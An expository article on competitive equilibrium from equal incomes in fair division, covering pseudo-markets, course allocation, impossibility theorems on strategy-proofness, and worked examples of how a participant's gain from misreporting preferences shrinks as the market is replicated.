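# Incentives to misreport in competitive equilibrium from equal incomes: why they vanish only in large markets, and how they are measured

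## How equal budgets and market prices divide goods

Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI) is a rule for dividing goods among people who have equal claims to them. Everyone receives the same budget of artificial money that has no use outside the division. The organiser then looks for prices at which total purchases exactly match the supply when each participant buys the best bundle they can afford. Economists study the rule as a standard of fairness, and some universities use a version of it to allocate seats in popular courses, which they do not want to sell for real money.

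The right prices depend on what people want, and the organiser can learn that only by asking. A participant whose answer affects the prices may therefore have a reason to answer falsely. The strength of this incentive depends largely on how many other people are in the market.

The fairness test behind the rule, which predates the rule, is whether anyone would rather have someone else's share. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of the field, credits the economist Duncan Foley, who proposed the test in 1967. Jan Tinbergen had described the same test in 1953, after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, but it became widely known through Foley. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, combined the test with economic efficiency, and a market with equal budgets satisfies both.

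### The model

Suppose *n* participants divide *m* goods, with one unit of each good available. For now, every good is divisible, like land or machine time. A bundle is a list of amounts x₁, …, xₘ, one for each good. Each participant has a budget of 1 and a utility function *u*, which assigns higher numbers to bundles she likes better. If good *j* has price pⱼ per unit, a bundle costs p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ, and she can afford it if the total is at most 1. Her demand is the affordable bundle with the highest utility. The money is worthless afterwards, so she gains nothing by saving it.

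A competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI) consists of prices and an allocation for which everyone has the same budget, everyone gets the bundle they like best among those the budget can buy, and total demand for each good equals its supply. Thomson defines it by a procedure that gives the same allocation: each of the *n* people starts with 1/*n* of every good, and they all trade at market prices. A CEEI exists under textbook assumptions: people prefer more to less, they do not dislike mixtures of bundles, and small changes in a bundle do not cause jumps in how much they like it.

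An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another participant's bundle to her own. A CEEI is envy-free because all budgets are equal, so each participant could have bought anyone else's bundle but chose her own.

An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other division of the same goods makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose a CEEI failed this test. In the better division, the person who gains would hold a bundle costing more than 1, or she would already have bought it, and everyone else would hold a bundle costing at least 1. Together these bundles would cost more than *n*, but the entire supply costs exactly *n*, so no such division exists. (The "at least 1" relies on more being better. Anyone who could get an equally good bundle for less than 1 would have spent the change on something extra.)

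### Three kinds of preferences

Most of the theory of misreporting works with three utility functions. In each, the numbers a₁, …, aₘ describe one participant's tastes.

| Form | Utility of a bundle | What a budget of 1 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ | Only goods with the highest value per unit of money, aⱼ/pⱼ |
| Cobb-Douglas | x₁^a₁ × … × xₘ^aₘ, with weights that sum to 1 | aⱼ/pⱼ units of good *j*, so a share aⱼ of the budget goes to good *j* |
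| Leontief | The smallest of x₁/a₁, …, xₘ/aₘ | Goods in the fixed proportions a₁ : … : aₘ |

With linear utility the goods are perfect substitutes, and a small change in price can switch a person's whole budget from one good to another. With Leontief utility the goods are perfect complements. For example, a computing job that needs two units of memory per processor gains nothing from a third unit of memory alone. Cobb-Douglas utility lies between the two, and it is the easiest to calculate with because each person spends a fixed share of her budget on each good, whatever the prices.

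Two people with Cobb-Douglas utilities and budgets of 1 divide one unit each of two goods. The first person has weight 3/4 on good 1 and 1/4 on good 2; the second has weight 1/4 on good 1 and 3/4 on good 2. The first person demands (3/4)/p₁ units of good 1 and the second demands (1/4)/p₁, for a total of 1/p₁. This total must equal the one unit available, so the equilibrium price is p₁ = 1. The same calculation gives p₂ = 1.

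At these prices the first person receives 0.75 of good 1 and 0.25 of good 2, and the second receives the reverse. The first person's utility is 0.75^0.75 × 0.25^0.25, or about 0.57. She would get 0.50 from an equal split of both goods and about 0.33 from the other person's bundle. The price of good 1 is the sum of the two people's weights on it, 3/4 + 1/4, so her own weight makes up three quarters of the price she pays. She could do better by understating it.

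When utilities are linear, the CEEI allocation can also be found by maximising the product of the participants' utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, trace this equivalence to the Eisenberg-Gale program, an optimisation problem that maximises the product over all feasible divisions. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the utilities' logarithms, log u₁ + … + log uₙ. At the maximum, each good *j* has a shadow price pⱼ, the rate at which the sum would rise if there were slightly more of that good.

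These shadow prices are the equilibrium prices. Let aᵢⱼ be the value of a unit of good *j* to participant *i*, and uᵢ her utility at the maximum. Giving her slightly more of good *j* raises the sum at the rate aᵢⱼ/uᵢ. This rate equals pⱼ for every good she receives and cannot exceed pⱼ for any other good, because then moving some of that good to her would raise the sum. So aᵢⱼ/pⱼ equals uᵢ for every good she holds and is no higher for any other, which means that she holds only goods with the highest value per unit of money. Her spending is the sum of aᵢⱼxᵢⱼ/uᵢ over all goods, which equals uᵢ/uᵢ = 1, her budget.

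In an example from Aziz and Brown, one person values two goods at 3 and 2 per unit, and the other values them at 1 and 0. The first person gets all of good 2, since the second has no use for it. If the first person also gets a fraction *x* of good 1, the product of utilities is (3x + 2)(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/6. With a budget of 1 each, the matching prices are 6/5 and 4/5. The first person spends 1/5 on good 1 and 4/5 on good 2, and the second spends everything on the remaining 5/6 of good 1.

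### Selling chances: the pseudo-market

Some goods, such as dormitory rooms, cannot be divided. For such goods, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, proposed a market in which participants use artificial money to buy probabilities of receiving each object. This scheme is now known as a pseudo-market. The assignment of Harvard freshmen to residential houses partly motivated their work.

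Each person receives exactly one position, and each position has a fixed number of places. Everyone reports a utility for each position, and her expected utility from a lottery over positions is the average of these numbers, weighted by her chance of getting each position. The organiser gives everyone the same budget and sets a price for each position. If a position costs 2, a 40 percent chance of it costs 0.8. Each person then gets the lottery with the highest expected utility among those she can afford whose chances add up to 1. If several lotteries tie, she gets the cheapest, because the more expensive ones contain chances that other people value more, and the proof of efficiency fails without this rule. The market clears when the chances people buy in each position add up to its number of places.

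Suppose three people are to be housed, with one place in house A and two in house B. Two of them prefer A and the third prefers B. If each has a budget of 1, the clearing prices are 2 for A and 0 for B. The first two each spend their budget on a half chance of A and take a half chance of B for free. The third takes B for certain.

Their lotteries cannot be drawn separately, since both people might then win the single place in A. Tröbst and Vazirani (2025), in *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets*, describe the standard remedy, which uses Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann's theorem that any consistent table of chances is a weighted mixture of complete assignments. The organiser draws one complete assignment with those weights, so everyone faces exactly the odds she bought. Here this is a coin toss between the first two people.

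Asking people how much they value each position, not just how they rank them, can make everyone better off. Hylland and Zeckhauser consider three people and three single positions. Two people value the positions at 100, 10 and 0, and the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. All three rank the positions the same way, so if they choose in random order, each has a one-third chance of each position. Their expected utilities are about 36.7, 36.7 and 60. If the third person takes the middle position and the other two toss a coin for the top one, their expected utilities rise to 50, 50 and 80.

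Envy-freeness and efficiency here apply to the lotteries before the draw. Afterward, the loser may well envy the winner. The pseudo-market also differs from plain CEEI because each person's chances must add up to 1. In Aziz and Brown's two-person example, each person gets half of each good under the pseudo-market. The second person's utility falls from 5/6 under plain CEEI to 1/2, because half of her allocation must be a good she does not want.

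### Course schedules and approximate equilibrium

Students want several courses at once, and a course's value to a student can depend on the rest of her timetable. When seats can't be divided and budgets are exactly equal, there may be no equilibrium. For example, suppose two students each have a budget of 1 and want the same single seat. Both try to buy it at any price up to 1, and neither can afford it at a higher price.

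Giving the two students slightly different budgets solves the problem. If one has 1 and the other 1.02, a price of 1.01 clears the market. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish 2008; final version 2011) turns this observation into a general method called approximate CEEI, or A-CEEI. Students report their preferences over the schedules they are allowed to take. The organiser gives each student a budget between 1 and 1 + β, usually at random, where β is a small positive number. A computer then finds prices that approximately clear the market when each student gets her favourite affordable schedule.

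For a course with a positive price, the error is the number of seats students demand minus the number available, so both excess demand and empty seats count. For a free course, only excess demand counts. The clearing error α is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all courses.

Budish proved that for any β above zero there are prices with a clearing error of at most √(2kM)/2, where *k* is the number of courses per student and *M* the number of courses on offer. At Harvard Business School, with *k* = 5 and *M* = 50, the bound is about 11, which would allow an error of 11 seats in one course, or of 3 seats in each of 13 courses, out of about 4,500 seats each semester. The bound does not depend on the number of students or seats, so in a large school the error is a tiny share of the total. The error can also be far below the bound. In *Practical algorithms and experimentally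 validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) found prices with no error on every real set of course data they tried.

Unequal budgets weaken the fairness guarantee. A student with a budget of 1.00 may envy a student with 1.02 who could just afford a popular course. But for small enough β, removing a single course from the envied schedule removes the envy. Budish illustrates this with two people who divide a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. If one person chooses two objects first, she takes both diamonds and leaves the other person the rocks. When the budgets are nearly equal, prices can prevent either person from affording both diamonds, so one gets the big diamond and the other gets the small one.

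### Reports and strategy-proofness

In all these versions, participants tell the organiser what they want, and a computer buys on their behalf. A participant's type is her full preferences, which is a list of weights in the Cobb-Douglas example, a number for each house in the pseudo-market, and a ranking of schedules in course allocation. Her report is what she tells the organiser her type is, and a misreport is any report that differs from her true type.

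A mechanism is a rule that turns reports into an allocation. It is strategy-proof if reporting the truth is a best choice whatever the others report. Let f(r, s) be the bundle a participant receives when she reports *r* and the others report *s*. If her true type is *t* and her true utility function is *u*, the condition is u(f(t, s)) ≥ u(f(r, s)) for every possible *r* and *s*. A mechanism is therefore not strategy-proof if even one lie is profitable against some set of reports by the others.

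Designers want this property partly because the proofs of envy-freeness and efficiency apply to reported preferences. If people misreport, the allocation may be neither fair nor efficient by their true preferences. Hylland and Zeckhauser concede that honesty has no value in itself here, and that lies would be harmless if they still led to efficient outcomes. They want each person to have a best answer that she can work out from her own preferences, without guessing at everyone else's.

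Harvard's housing lottery gave some students a reason to misreport their preferences. From 1977, the college assigned places in each house to students who had listed it first, and only then considered second choices. A student whose favourite house was popular could do better by listing her second favourite first, because that house might be full by the time the college considered second choices. Administrators believed that many students did this.

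Strategy-proofness is hard to combine with efficiency and fairness. When the organiser allocates chances of receiving single objects, no mechanism is envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof, a result that Tröbst and Vazirani attribute to Lin Zhou (1990). When people need bundles of indivisible objects, the only efficient and strategy-proof mechanisms are dictatorships, in which one person picks everything she wants before the next person picks anything. CEEI and related mechanisms keep the fairness but are not strictly strategy-proof.

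The remaining incentive to report honestly depends on two conditions, which Hylland and Zeckhauser set out for the pseudo-market. The first is that the organiser buys each participant what she would have bought for herself at the going prices. Some university bidding systems that use artificial money don't meet this condition. In one that Budish criticises, students spread 1,000 points over courses and the highest bids win the seats. Suppose a student bids 700, 200, 50 and 50 on four courses, in line with what they are worth to her, and the winning bids are 900, 250, 100 and 75. She gets nothing, although the first and third courses together cost exactly 1,000 points and no affordable schedule is worth more to her. At those prices, CEEI would have bought her that pair or one she liked just as much.

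The second condition is that no participant can noticeably move prices in her own favour, which depends on how many people are interested in each good. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) later proved that the pseudo-market becomes approximately truthful as the number of participants grows, but the condition fails with two people and two goods.

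## How one participant in a small market gains by misreporting

The computer uses a participant's report both to choose her bundle at the going prices and to calculate the demand that determines those prices. If the prices were fixed, she would do best to report truthfully. But in a small market her report moves the prices, and a false report can move them far enough in her favour that the gain outweighs the loss from having her bundle chosen using false preferences.

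Babaioff, Lucier and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* that traders in ordinary markets may also ask for less than they want in the hope of better prices. They credit Leonid Hurwicz with describing this as a game in 1972. In the game, each person reports preferences, the organiser computes the equilibrium from these reports, and each person judges the result by her true preferences. Hurwicz observed that someone may gain by lying even when everyone else is honest.

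### Understating demand for a favourite good

The two people in the earlier example have Cobb-Douglas utilities and divide one unit of each of two goods. The first puts weight 3/4 on good 1 and 1/4 on good 2, and the second does the reverse.

Now suppose the second person stays honest while the first reports a weight of *r* on good 1 and 1 − *r* on good 2. The price of each good equals the total amount that the two people spend on it:

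p₁ = r + 1/4 and p₂ = (1 − r) + 3/4 = 7/4 − r.

The first person receives r/(r + 1/4) of good 1 and (1 − r)/(7/4 − r) of good 2. She wants to maximise her true utility, or equivalently its logarithm:

(3/4) log[r/(r + 1/4)] + (1/4) log[(1 − r)/(7/4 − r)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives r(r + 1/4) = (1 − r)(7/4 − r). The r² terms cancel, which leaves 3r = 7/4, so her best report is r = 7/12, or about 0.583.

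| Reported weight on good 1 | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Good 1 received | Good 2 received | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (the truth) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.570 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.737 | 0.286 | 0.581 |
| 0.583 (her best report) | 0.833 | 1.167 | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.592 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.587 |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 0.615 | 0.444 | 0.567 |

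The best lie raises her utility by about 3.8 percent. If prices had stayed at 1, the same lie would have bought her 0.583 of good 1 and 0.417 of good 2, for a utility of 0.536. Dividing her budget badly therefore lowers her utility by 0.034, while the change in prices raises it by 0.055. If she moves her report further from the truth, to a weight of 0.40, she does slightly worse than if she had told the truth.

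Even a small misreport benefits her. If she reports 0.74 instead of 0.75, the price of good 1 falls by 0.01 and the price of good 2 rises by 0.01. In the bundle she would get by reporting truthfully, good 1 now costs 0.0075 less and good 2 costs 0.0025 more, which saves her half a percent of her budget. Dividing her budget slightly wrongly lowers her utility by only about 0.03 percent, because her true division was the best one at the old prices and small departures from a maximum have very little effect.

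The two prices always add up to 2, since the two budgets together buy the entire supply, so lowering one price raises the other by the same amount. She gains from making good 1 cheaper because she buys more of it than of good 2. If both people had the same weights, each would receive half of each good, the two price changes would cancel out, and neither person could gain by lying.

Her gain comes at the expense of the second person, whose utility falls from 0.570 to 0.531. Her lie also makes the allocation inefficient for their true preferences, although it is efficient for the preferences they reported. Both would be better off if she then gave the second person 0.05 of good 2 in return for 0.05 of good 1.

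The second person can lie as well. If each of them reports a weight of about 0.634 on their favourite good, neither can gain by changing their report. Prices return to 1, and each person receives 0.634 of their favourite good and 0.366 of the other. Each has a utility of 0.553, which is lower than if both had been honest.

Babaioff and colleagues credit Yoshihiko Otani and Joseph Sicilian with showing that strategic reports can lead to inefficient outcomes of this kind. Babaioff and colleagues also bound the inefficiency in a related market, where people pay for indivisible goods with real money. If having one good never makes people want another one more, and nobody bids so high that they risk a loss, every equilibrium of the reporting game achieves at least a quarter of the maximum total value. This guarantee holds for markets of any size, but it does not directly apply to CEEI, where the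 money is worthless outside the market.

### Overstating demand for a contested good

With linear utility the gain can be much larger. Suppose the first person values good 1 at 0.6 per unit and good 2 at 0.4, while the second person wants only good 1. This is Aziz and Brown's two-person example with the first person's values rescaled to add up to 1. When both report honestly, the prices are still 1.2 and 0.8, and the first person still gets 1/6 of good 1 and all of good 2. Her utility is 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 = 0.5.

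Now she reports values of *a* and 1 − *a*, where *a* is greater than 1/2. The computer maximises the product of the reported utilities. If *x* is her share of good 1, this product is (ax + 1 − a)(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1 − 1/(2a). The second person spends a budget of 1 on the remaining 1/(2a), so the price of good 1 is 2a. The price of good 2 is 2 − 2a. By her true values, her utility is

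0.6 × (1 − 1/(2a)) + 0.4 = 1 − 0.3/a.

If she reports values of 0.9 for good 1 and 0.1 for good 2, the prices are 1.8 and 0.2. She pays 0.2 for good 2 and has 0.8 left, which buys 4/9 of good 1. Her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.667. As *a*, her reported value for good 1, approaches 1, her utility approaches 0.7, a gain of 40 percent. She cannot safely report that good 2 is worth nothing to her, because the organiser would then have no reason to give it to her.

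Nobody else wants good 2, so its price depends only on how much she appears willing to pay for it. If she understates its value, she gets it at a lower price and spends the savings on good 1, which both people want. This raises the price of good 1, but she still gets more of it than she would by reporting truthfully.

After this lie, still no trade could benefit both people, because the first person has all of good 2, which is useless to the second. Neither envies the other. But the second person's share of good 1 falls from 5/6 to 5/9, because the first person has understated how much she values good 2, which she gets without competition.

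A participant can gain by misreporting her values without changing her ranking of the goods, as Aziz and Brown show in a market with five people and five goods. The first person values good 1 at 10 and every other good at 1. Nobody else values good 1 highly enough to buy any of it at the equilibrium price. When everyone reports honestly, she spends her whole budget of 1 on good 1, so its price is 1 and her utility is 10.

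She then reports that each of the other goods is worth 8 to her. The price of good 1 falls to 10/13, or about 0.77, and she spends the remaining 3/13 of her budget on 3/8 of a unit of other goods. Her utility, by her true values, is 10.375.

In all three examples, the participant understates her relative demand for the good of which she is the main buyer. Her own spending makes up most of that good's price, so she benefits most when that price falls.

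### Hurwicz's impossibility theorem

Hurwicz proved in 1972 that when two people exchange two goods, a strategy-proof rule must give up either efficiency or individual rationality. A rule is individually rational if nobody ends up with a bundle she likes less than the one she started with. The theorem applies to rules that have to work for all continuous preferences under which people want more of each good and like mixtures. *Impossibility Results for Parametrized Notions of Efficiency and Strategy-proofness in Exchange Economies* (Cho 2013) describes the theorem and its assumptions.

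CEEI is efficient. It is also individually rational if everyone starts with an equal share of each good, because that share costs exactly one budget and each person could always buy it. CEEI therefore has both of these properties but lacks strategy-proofness.

The conflict appears even with linear utilities. Suppose two people each start with half of each of two goods. The first values the goods at 0.75 and 0.25 per unit, and the second values them at 0.25 and 0.75, so each person's starting bundle is worth 0.5 to them. Consider any rule that is efficient and individually rational.

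1. The first person cares relatively more about good 1. If she held some of good 2 while the second person held some of good 1, a swap could benefit both. So in an efficient allocation, either she has no good 2 or the second person has no good 1.
2. If she has no good 2, her utility is at most 0.75. If the second person has no good 1, that person's utility is at most 0.75. At least one of them therefore gets 0.75 or less. Suppose it is the first person, since the argument for the second is a mirror image.
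3. She now reports values of 0.3 and 0.7. By this report she still cares relatively more about good 1 than the second person does, so step 1 still applies.
4. By the same report, her starting bundle is worth 0.5 to her, and a bundle without good 2 is worth at most 0.3. An individually rational rule cannot give her such a bundle. The second person must therefore have no good 1, and she gets all of it.
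5. She must also get an amount *x* of good 2 that satisfies 0.3 + 0.7x ≥ 0.5, so *x* is at least 2/7. By her true values, her bundle is worth at least 0.75 + 0.25 × 2/7, or about 0.82.

The lie is profitable under every efficient and individually rational rule because it makes her starting bundle look more attractive to her than it is, and any such rule must compensate her for giving it up. Under CEEI, her false report leads to prices of 0.6 and 1.4, and she gets 2/7 of good 2.

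Later work ruled out several ways around the theorem. Shigehiro Serizawa extended it to any number of people and goods in 2002. Hurwicz and Walker's *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (1990) shows that a strategy-proof mechanism whose outcomes change continuously with the reports is inefficient on an open and dense set of economies, unless the participants fall into separate groups with no possible conflict between them. Economies where such a mechanism is inefficient therefore lie arbitrarily close to every possible economy.

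Cho asked whether requiring only partial efficiency would help, measuring how far an allocation is from the nearest efficient one as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. For two people with linear preferences, no individually rational and strategy-proof rule can keep this fraction below any fixed limit less than 1. A similar result holds for a weaker form of strategy-proofness, under which a lie may get a person a bundle she prefers to the one she gets by being honest, but only if it is within a set distance of a bundle she doesn't prefer. Cho acknowledges that we can learn little about welfare from distances between bundles, so the theorem doesn't rule out that lies bring only a negligible gain in utility.

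### Why efficiency and honesty conflict

*Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014) traces the conflict to a problem familiar from auctions. Suppose two people divide one unit of good *x* and a fixed amount *Y* of good *y*. A person's utility is θ√x + y, where θ > 0 measures how much she likes good *x*. Good *y* works like money, because an extra unit is always worth the same to everyone.

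If both people have some of each good, an efficient rule must divide good *x* in proportion to θ₁² and θ₂², which maximises the sum of the two utilities. The first person's share of good *x* is then θ₁²/R², where R = √(θ₁² + θ₂²), and the sum of utilities is R + Y.

Strategy-proofness requires the first person's utility to rise with θ₁ at the rate √x₁ = θ₁/R. Otherwise, she could gain by reporting a slightly higher or lower θ₁. Integrating this rate over θ₁ gives her a utility of R plus a term that depends only on θ₂. Likewise, the second person's utility is R plus a term that depends only on θ₁.

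The two utilities add up to 2R plus these two amounts, and this total must equal R + Y. So R would have to be the sum of a term that depends only on θ₁ and a term that depends only on θ₂. Then R(3, 3) + R(4, 4) would equal R(3, 4) + R(4, 3), but the first sum is about 9.90 and the second is 10. The transfers that make honesty worthwhile therefore do not balance, and a rule would have to bring in more of good *y* or throw some away.

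The calculation assumes that both people have some of each good. Goswami and colleagues also cover the remaining cases and show that every efficient and strategy-proof rule for two people in this market is a dictatorship, in which one person gets everything whatever the reports are. They reach the same conclusion for three or more people if the rule also satisfies a mild continuity condition and non-bossiness, which means that a person cannot change anyone else's bundle by changing her report unless her own bundle also changes.

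Dictatorships are efficient and strategy-proof, but they are not individually rational for the person who gets nothing, so giving up individual rationality does not lead to a fair rule. *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Exchange Economies* (Ju, 2001) reviews proofs that, with two people, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial, for increasingly narrow sets of preferences. Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin proved this in 1979 using discontinuous preferences. Lin Zhou proved it for continuous preferences in 1991, and James Schummer later proved it for linear utilities. Ju added several other cases, including people who divide income between periods. Kazuhiko Hashimoto proved it for Cobb-Douglas utilities in 2008, so restricting the market to either of the utility forms in the examples above would not remove the incentive to misreport.

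With more people, the person who receives everything can depend on the reports. But Serizawa and John Weymark proved that an efficient and strategy-proof rule cannot guarantee everyone even a tiny minimum bundle.

### Random assignment

The pseudo-market cannot be strategy-proof. *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems* (Zhou, 1990) proves that when at least three people are each assigned one of an equal number of objects, no rule is strategy-proof, symmetric and efficient with respect to the lotteries people receive. A rule is symmetric if people who report identical utilities receive equal expected utility. The pseudo-market is efficient in this sense, and it is symmetric because it is envy-free.

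*Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems* (Anno, 2024) gives a short proof of a slightly stronger theorem. The proof works as follows for three people and three houses, A, B and C.

Suppose all three people want only house A. By symmetry, each gets it with probability 1/3. Now suppose one of them also values house B, which nobody else wants. If nobody is to gain by misreporting, her chance of A must stay at 1/3. If it rose, someone who wanted only A would pretend to like B too. If it fell, someone who liked B very slightly would pretend not to like it at all.

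By repeating this kind of step, Anno arrives at a market in which all three people still want A most, the first and second also like B, and the third also likes C. Each still has a 1/3 chance of A. Under an efficient rule, whichever of the first two values B more has no chance of C, because otherwise a trade with the other could make her better off without making anyone worse off. So she gets B with probability 2/3, and the other of the two gets each house with probability 1/3.

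The person who values B less can now gain by overstating how much she values it. Suppose she values A at 1, B at 0.4 and C at 0, while her rival values B at 0.5. An honest report gives her an expected utility of 1/3 + 0.4/3, or about 0.47. If she reports 0.6 for B instead, she gets a 2/3 chance of B and keeps the same chance of A, which raises her expected utility to 0.6. No rule with the three properties can prevent this.

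Anno's version replaces symmetry with a weaker requirement for people who all want the same single object. It follows that no strategy-proof and efficient rule can even guarantee everyone a result at least as good as a lottery that gives equal chances of every object. This result is close to Hurwicz's theorem with an equal split as the starting point. The problem does not arise with two people and two objects, because they can toss a coin if both want the same object, and otherwise each takes their favourite.

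### Rules that make honesty safe

In *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, Jackson and Barbera (1995) worked out which rules are strategy-proof. For people who trade divisible goods, and under some further conditions that do not include efficiency, these are the rules that restrict trade to a limited number of proportions fixed beforehand. The number of available proportions can grow with the number of people. People's reports determine how much they trade, but cannot create a new rate of exchange.

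For example, suppose the two people with Cobb-Douglas utilities start with half of each good and can trade only one for one. Each reports how much they want to trade, and the organiser carries out the smaller amount. The first person wants to give up 0.25 of good 2 for 0.25 of good 1, and the second wants the opposite trade, so they reach the same allocation as under CEEI. Neither can gain by lying, because no report changes the rate. Asking for too much doesn't help the person who wants the smaller trade, and it has no effect for the other.

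The result is efficient only because the fixed rate happens to equal the ratio of the equilibrium prices. If the second person had equal weights on the two goods, that person would not want to trade one for one, and both people would keep their equal split, with a utility of 0.5 each. CEEI would set prices of 1.25 and 0.75 and raise both utilities to about 0.52. Jackson and Barbera conclude that their rules remain inefficient even as the economy grows. The Partial Allocation mechanism is also inefficient, because it withholds part of what each person would get under CEEI in order to keep reports honest.

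Leontief utilities, which describe people who want goods in fixed proportions, are an exception. Goswami and colleagues report a 2004 result by Antonio Nicolò that trading at fixed rates is both strategy-proof and efficient for such people. CEEI can still be manipulated in this case. Suppose the first person needs one unit of good 1 and half a unit of good 2 for each unit of utility, while the second needs the reverse. If both report honestly, both prices are 1 and each person's utility is 2/3. If the first person instead claims to need 2/3 of a unit of good 2, the price of good 1 falls to zero and the price of good 2 rises to 2. She then gets 0.75 of good 1 and 0.5 of good 2, which raises her utility to 0.75, although she cannot use all the good 2 she receives.

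For bundles of indivisible objects, such as course schedules, the options are even narrower: only dictatorships in which people choose one after another remain. Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, credit this result to Szilvia Pápai in 2001, Lars Ehlers and Bettina Klaus in 2003 and John Hatfield in 2009. Pápai and Hatfield assume non-bossiness, while Ehlers and Klaus require that no group can gain by lying together.

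Efficiency in these theorems is judged after any random draw, so choosing the dictators' order by lottery counts as efficient. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of picking first, but whoever picks last may be left with a very poor schedule. Azevedo and Budish note that such mechanisms do badly on fairness and on students' expected welfare. Approximate CEEI avoids these outcomes by giving up exact strategy-proofness, and some efficiency when its prices do not quite clear the market.

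### Preferences for which honesty survives

These theorems apply when people may report a wide enough range of preferences. CEEI can be exactly strategy-proof when the range is narrow. In the simplest case, reports do not affect prices. In Ju's example, people share risk, and each good is income in one possible state of the world, such as a good or a bad harvest. Everyone agrees on the probabilities, total income is the same in every state, and nobody likes risk. An equal split is then efficient whatever people's exact attitudes to risk are. Prices proportional to the probabilities support it as a CEEI, so the organiser does not need to ask people about their preferences.

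Participants also cannot gain by lying when goods are divisible and each person finds each good either useful or useless (a utility of 1 or 0). Aziz and Brown report that CEEI is then group-strategy-proof, which means that no group can help one of its members by lying without hurting another. To compute the allocation, the organiser finds the group of people with the smallest supply of useful goods per person, divides those goods so that everyone in the group gets the same amount, and repeats this with the remaining people and goods.

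Suppose two people like only good A, while a third likes both A and B. The first two get half of A each, and the third gets all of B. If the first person claims to like B too, each person gets 2/3 of a unit in total. The second person accepts only A and takes 2/3 of it, which leaves at most 1/3 for the first person. The rest of the first person's allocation is B, which is useless to her.

The 0-1 condition matters because CEEI is manipulable in the five-person market above, where each person has only two values, such as 10 and 1. The pseudo-market is still group-strategy-proof for such preferences. Each person's chances must add up to 1, so a person with values of 10 and 1 wants the highest possible chance of getting an object she values at 10. The lower value does not affect her choice, and she cannot gain by exaggerating it.

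Ortega (2017), in *Multi-unit Assignment under Dichotomous Preferences*, found that groups can manipulate the competitive solution even with 0-1 preferences when people can receive several objects but at most one copy of each. An example is job applicants who want one interview with each of several employers. Some members of the group pretend not to want an object until the number of people asking for it equals the number of copies. Its price can then fall to zero, and those who still receive it can spend their budgets on other scarce objects.

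## When a single report stops moving prices

In the two-person Cobb-Douglas market, the first person's own spending makes up most of the price of her favourite good. If a thousand other people also bought that good, her spending would hardly affect its price. She would then be close to a price taker, someone who treats prices as unaffected by her own report and so has no reason to lie.

A growing market does not always turn people into price takers. Whether it does, and how quickly, depends on how the other participants respond to prices.

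### Replicating the two examples

Economists often study large markets by copying small ones. A *k*-fold replica has *k* copies of every participant and *k* times the supply of every good. If everyone reports honestly, prices and each person's utility are the same for every *k*, so any change in the gain from lying comes from the size of the market.

The replicated Cobb-Douglas market has 2*k* people and *k* units of each good. Suppose one person with a true weight of 3/4 on good 1 reports 3/4 − *d* instead, and everyone else is honest. Total spending on good 1 falls from *k* to *k* − *d*, so the prices are

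p₁ = 1 − d/k and p₂ = 1 + d/k.

In the linear market, *k* people value good 1 at 0.6 per unit and good 2 at 0.4, and another *k* people want only good 1. The table gives the largest gain from misreporting for one person in the Cobb-Douglas market whose favourite good is good 1, and for one person in the linear market who values both goods.

| Copies (*k*) | People | Best report, Cobb-Douglas (truth: 0.75) | Gain, Cobb-Douglas | Gain, linear |
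|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.583 | 3.8% | up to 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.694 | 0.67% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.715 | 0.28% | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.740 | 0.024% | 0 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.749 | 0.0002% | 0 |

In the Cobb-Douglas market, a tenfold increase in size eventually cuts the gain about a hundredfold. Her honest bundle contains 0.75 of good 1 and 0.25 of good 2, so the price changes save her 0.75d/k − 0.25d/k, or d/(2k), of her budget. Dividing her budget wrongly costs her about (8/3)d² of her utility. Her net gain, as a fraction of her utility, is therefore roughly

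d/(2k) − (8/3)d².

Her gain is largest at d = 3/(32k), where it equals 3/(128k²). Her influence on prices is proportional to 1/k. Because that influence is small, the best distortion of her report is also proportional to 1/k, and the gain is proportional to the product of the two. For *k* = 10 the formula gives 0.023 percent, close to the exact figure.

The gain in the linear market disappears in a different way. At the honest prices of 1.2 and 0.8, people who want both goods get 0.5 utility per unit of money from either one, so they are indifferent between them. With two copies of the market, the person who lies has one honest twin. If she pushes the price of good 2 even slightly below 0.8, the twin spends a whole budget on good 2 and gets much of the benefit of the lower price. The liar's best report values good 1 at about 0.634, which raises her utility only from 0.5 to 0.507.

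With three copies, her two honest twins buy good 2 and leave her with about half a unit of each good. The two prices always add up to 2, so any fall in the price of good 2 raises the price of good 1 by the same amount. With four copies, she would hold more of good 1 than of good 2, and the lie would hurt her. From five copies on, the twins can afford the entire supply of good 2 at the honest prices. Their willingness to switch between the goods then fixes the price ratio, so her report cannot change it.

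Truthful reporting is exactly optimal for her in this replicated market, but CEEI is still not strategy-proof, because the twins remove her incentive to misreport only if they report their indifference.

### Conditions for the gain to vanish

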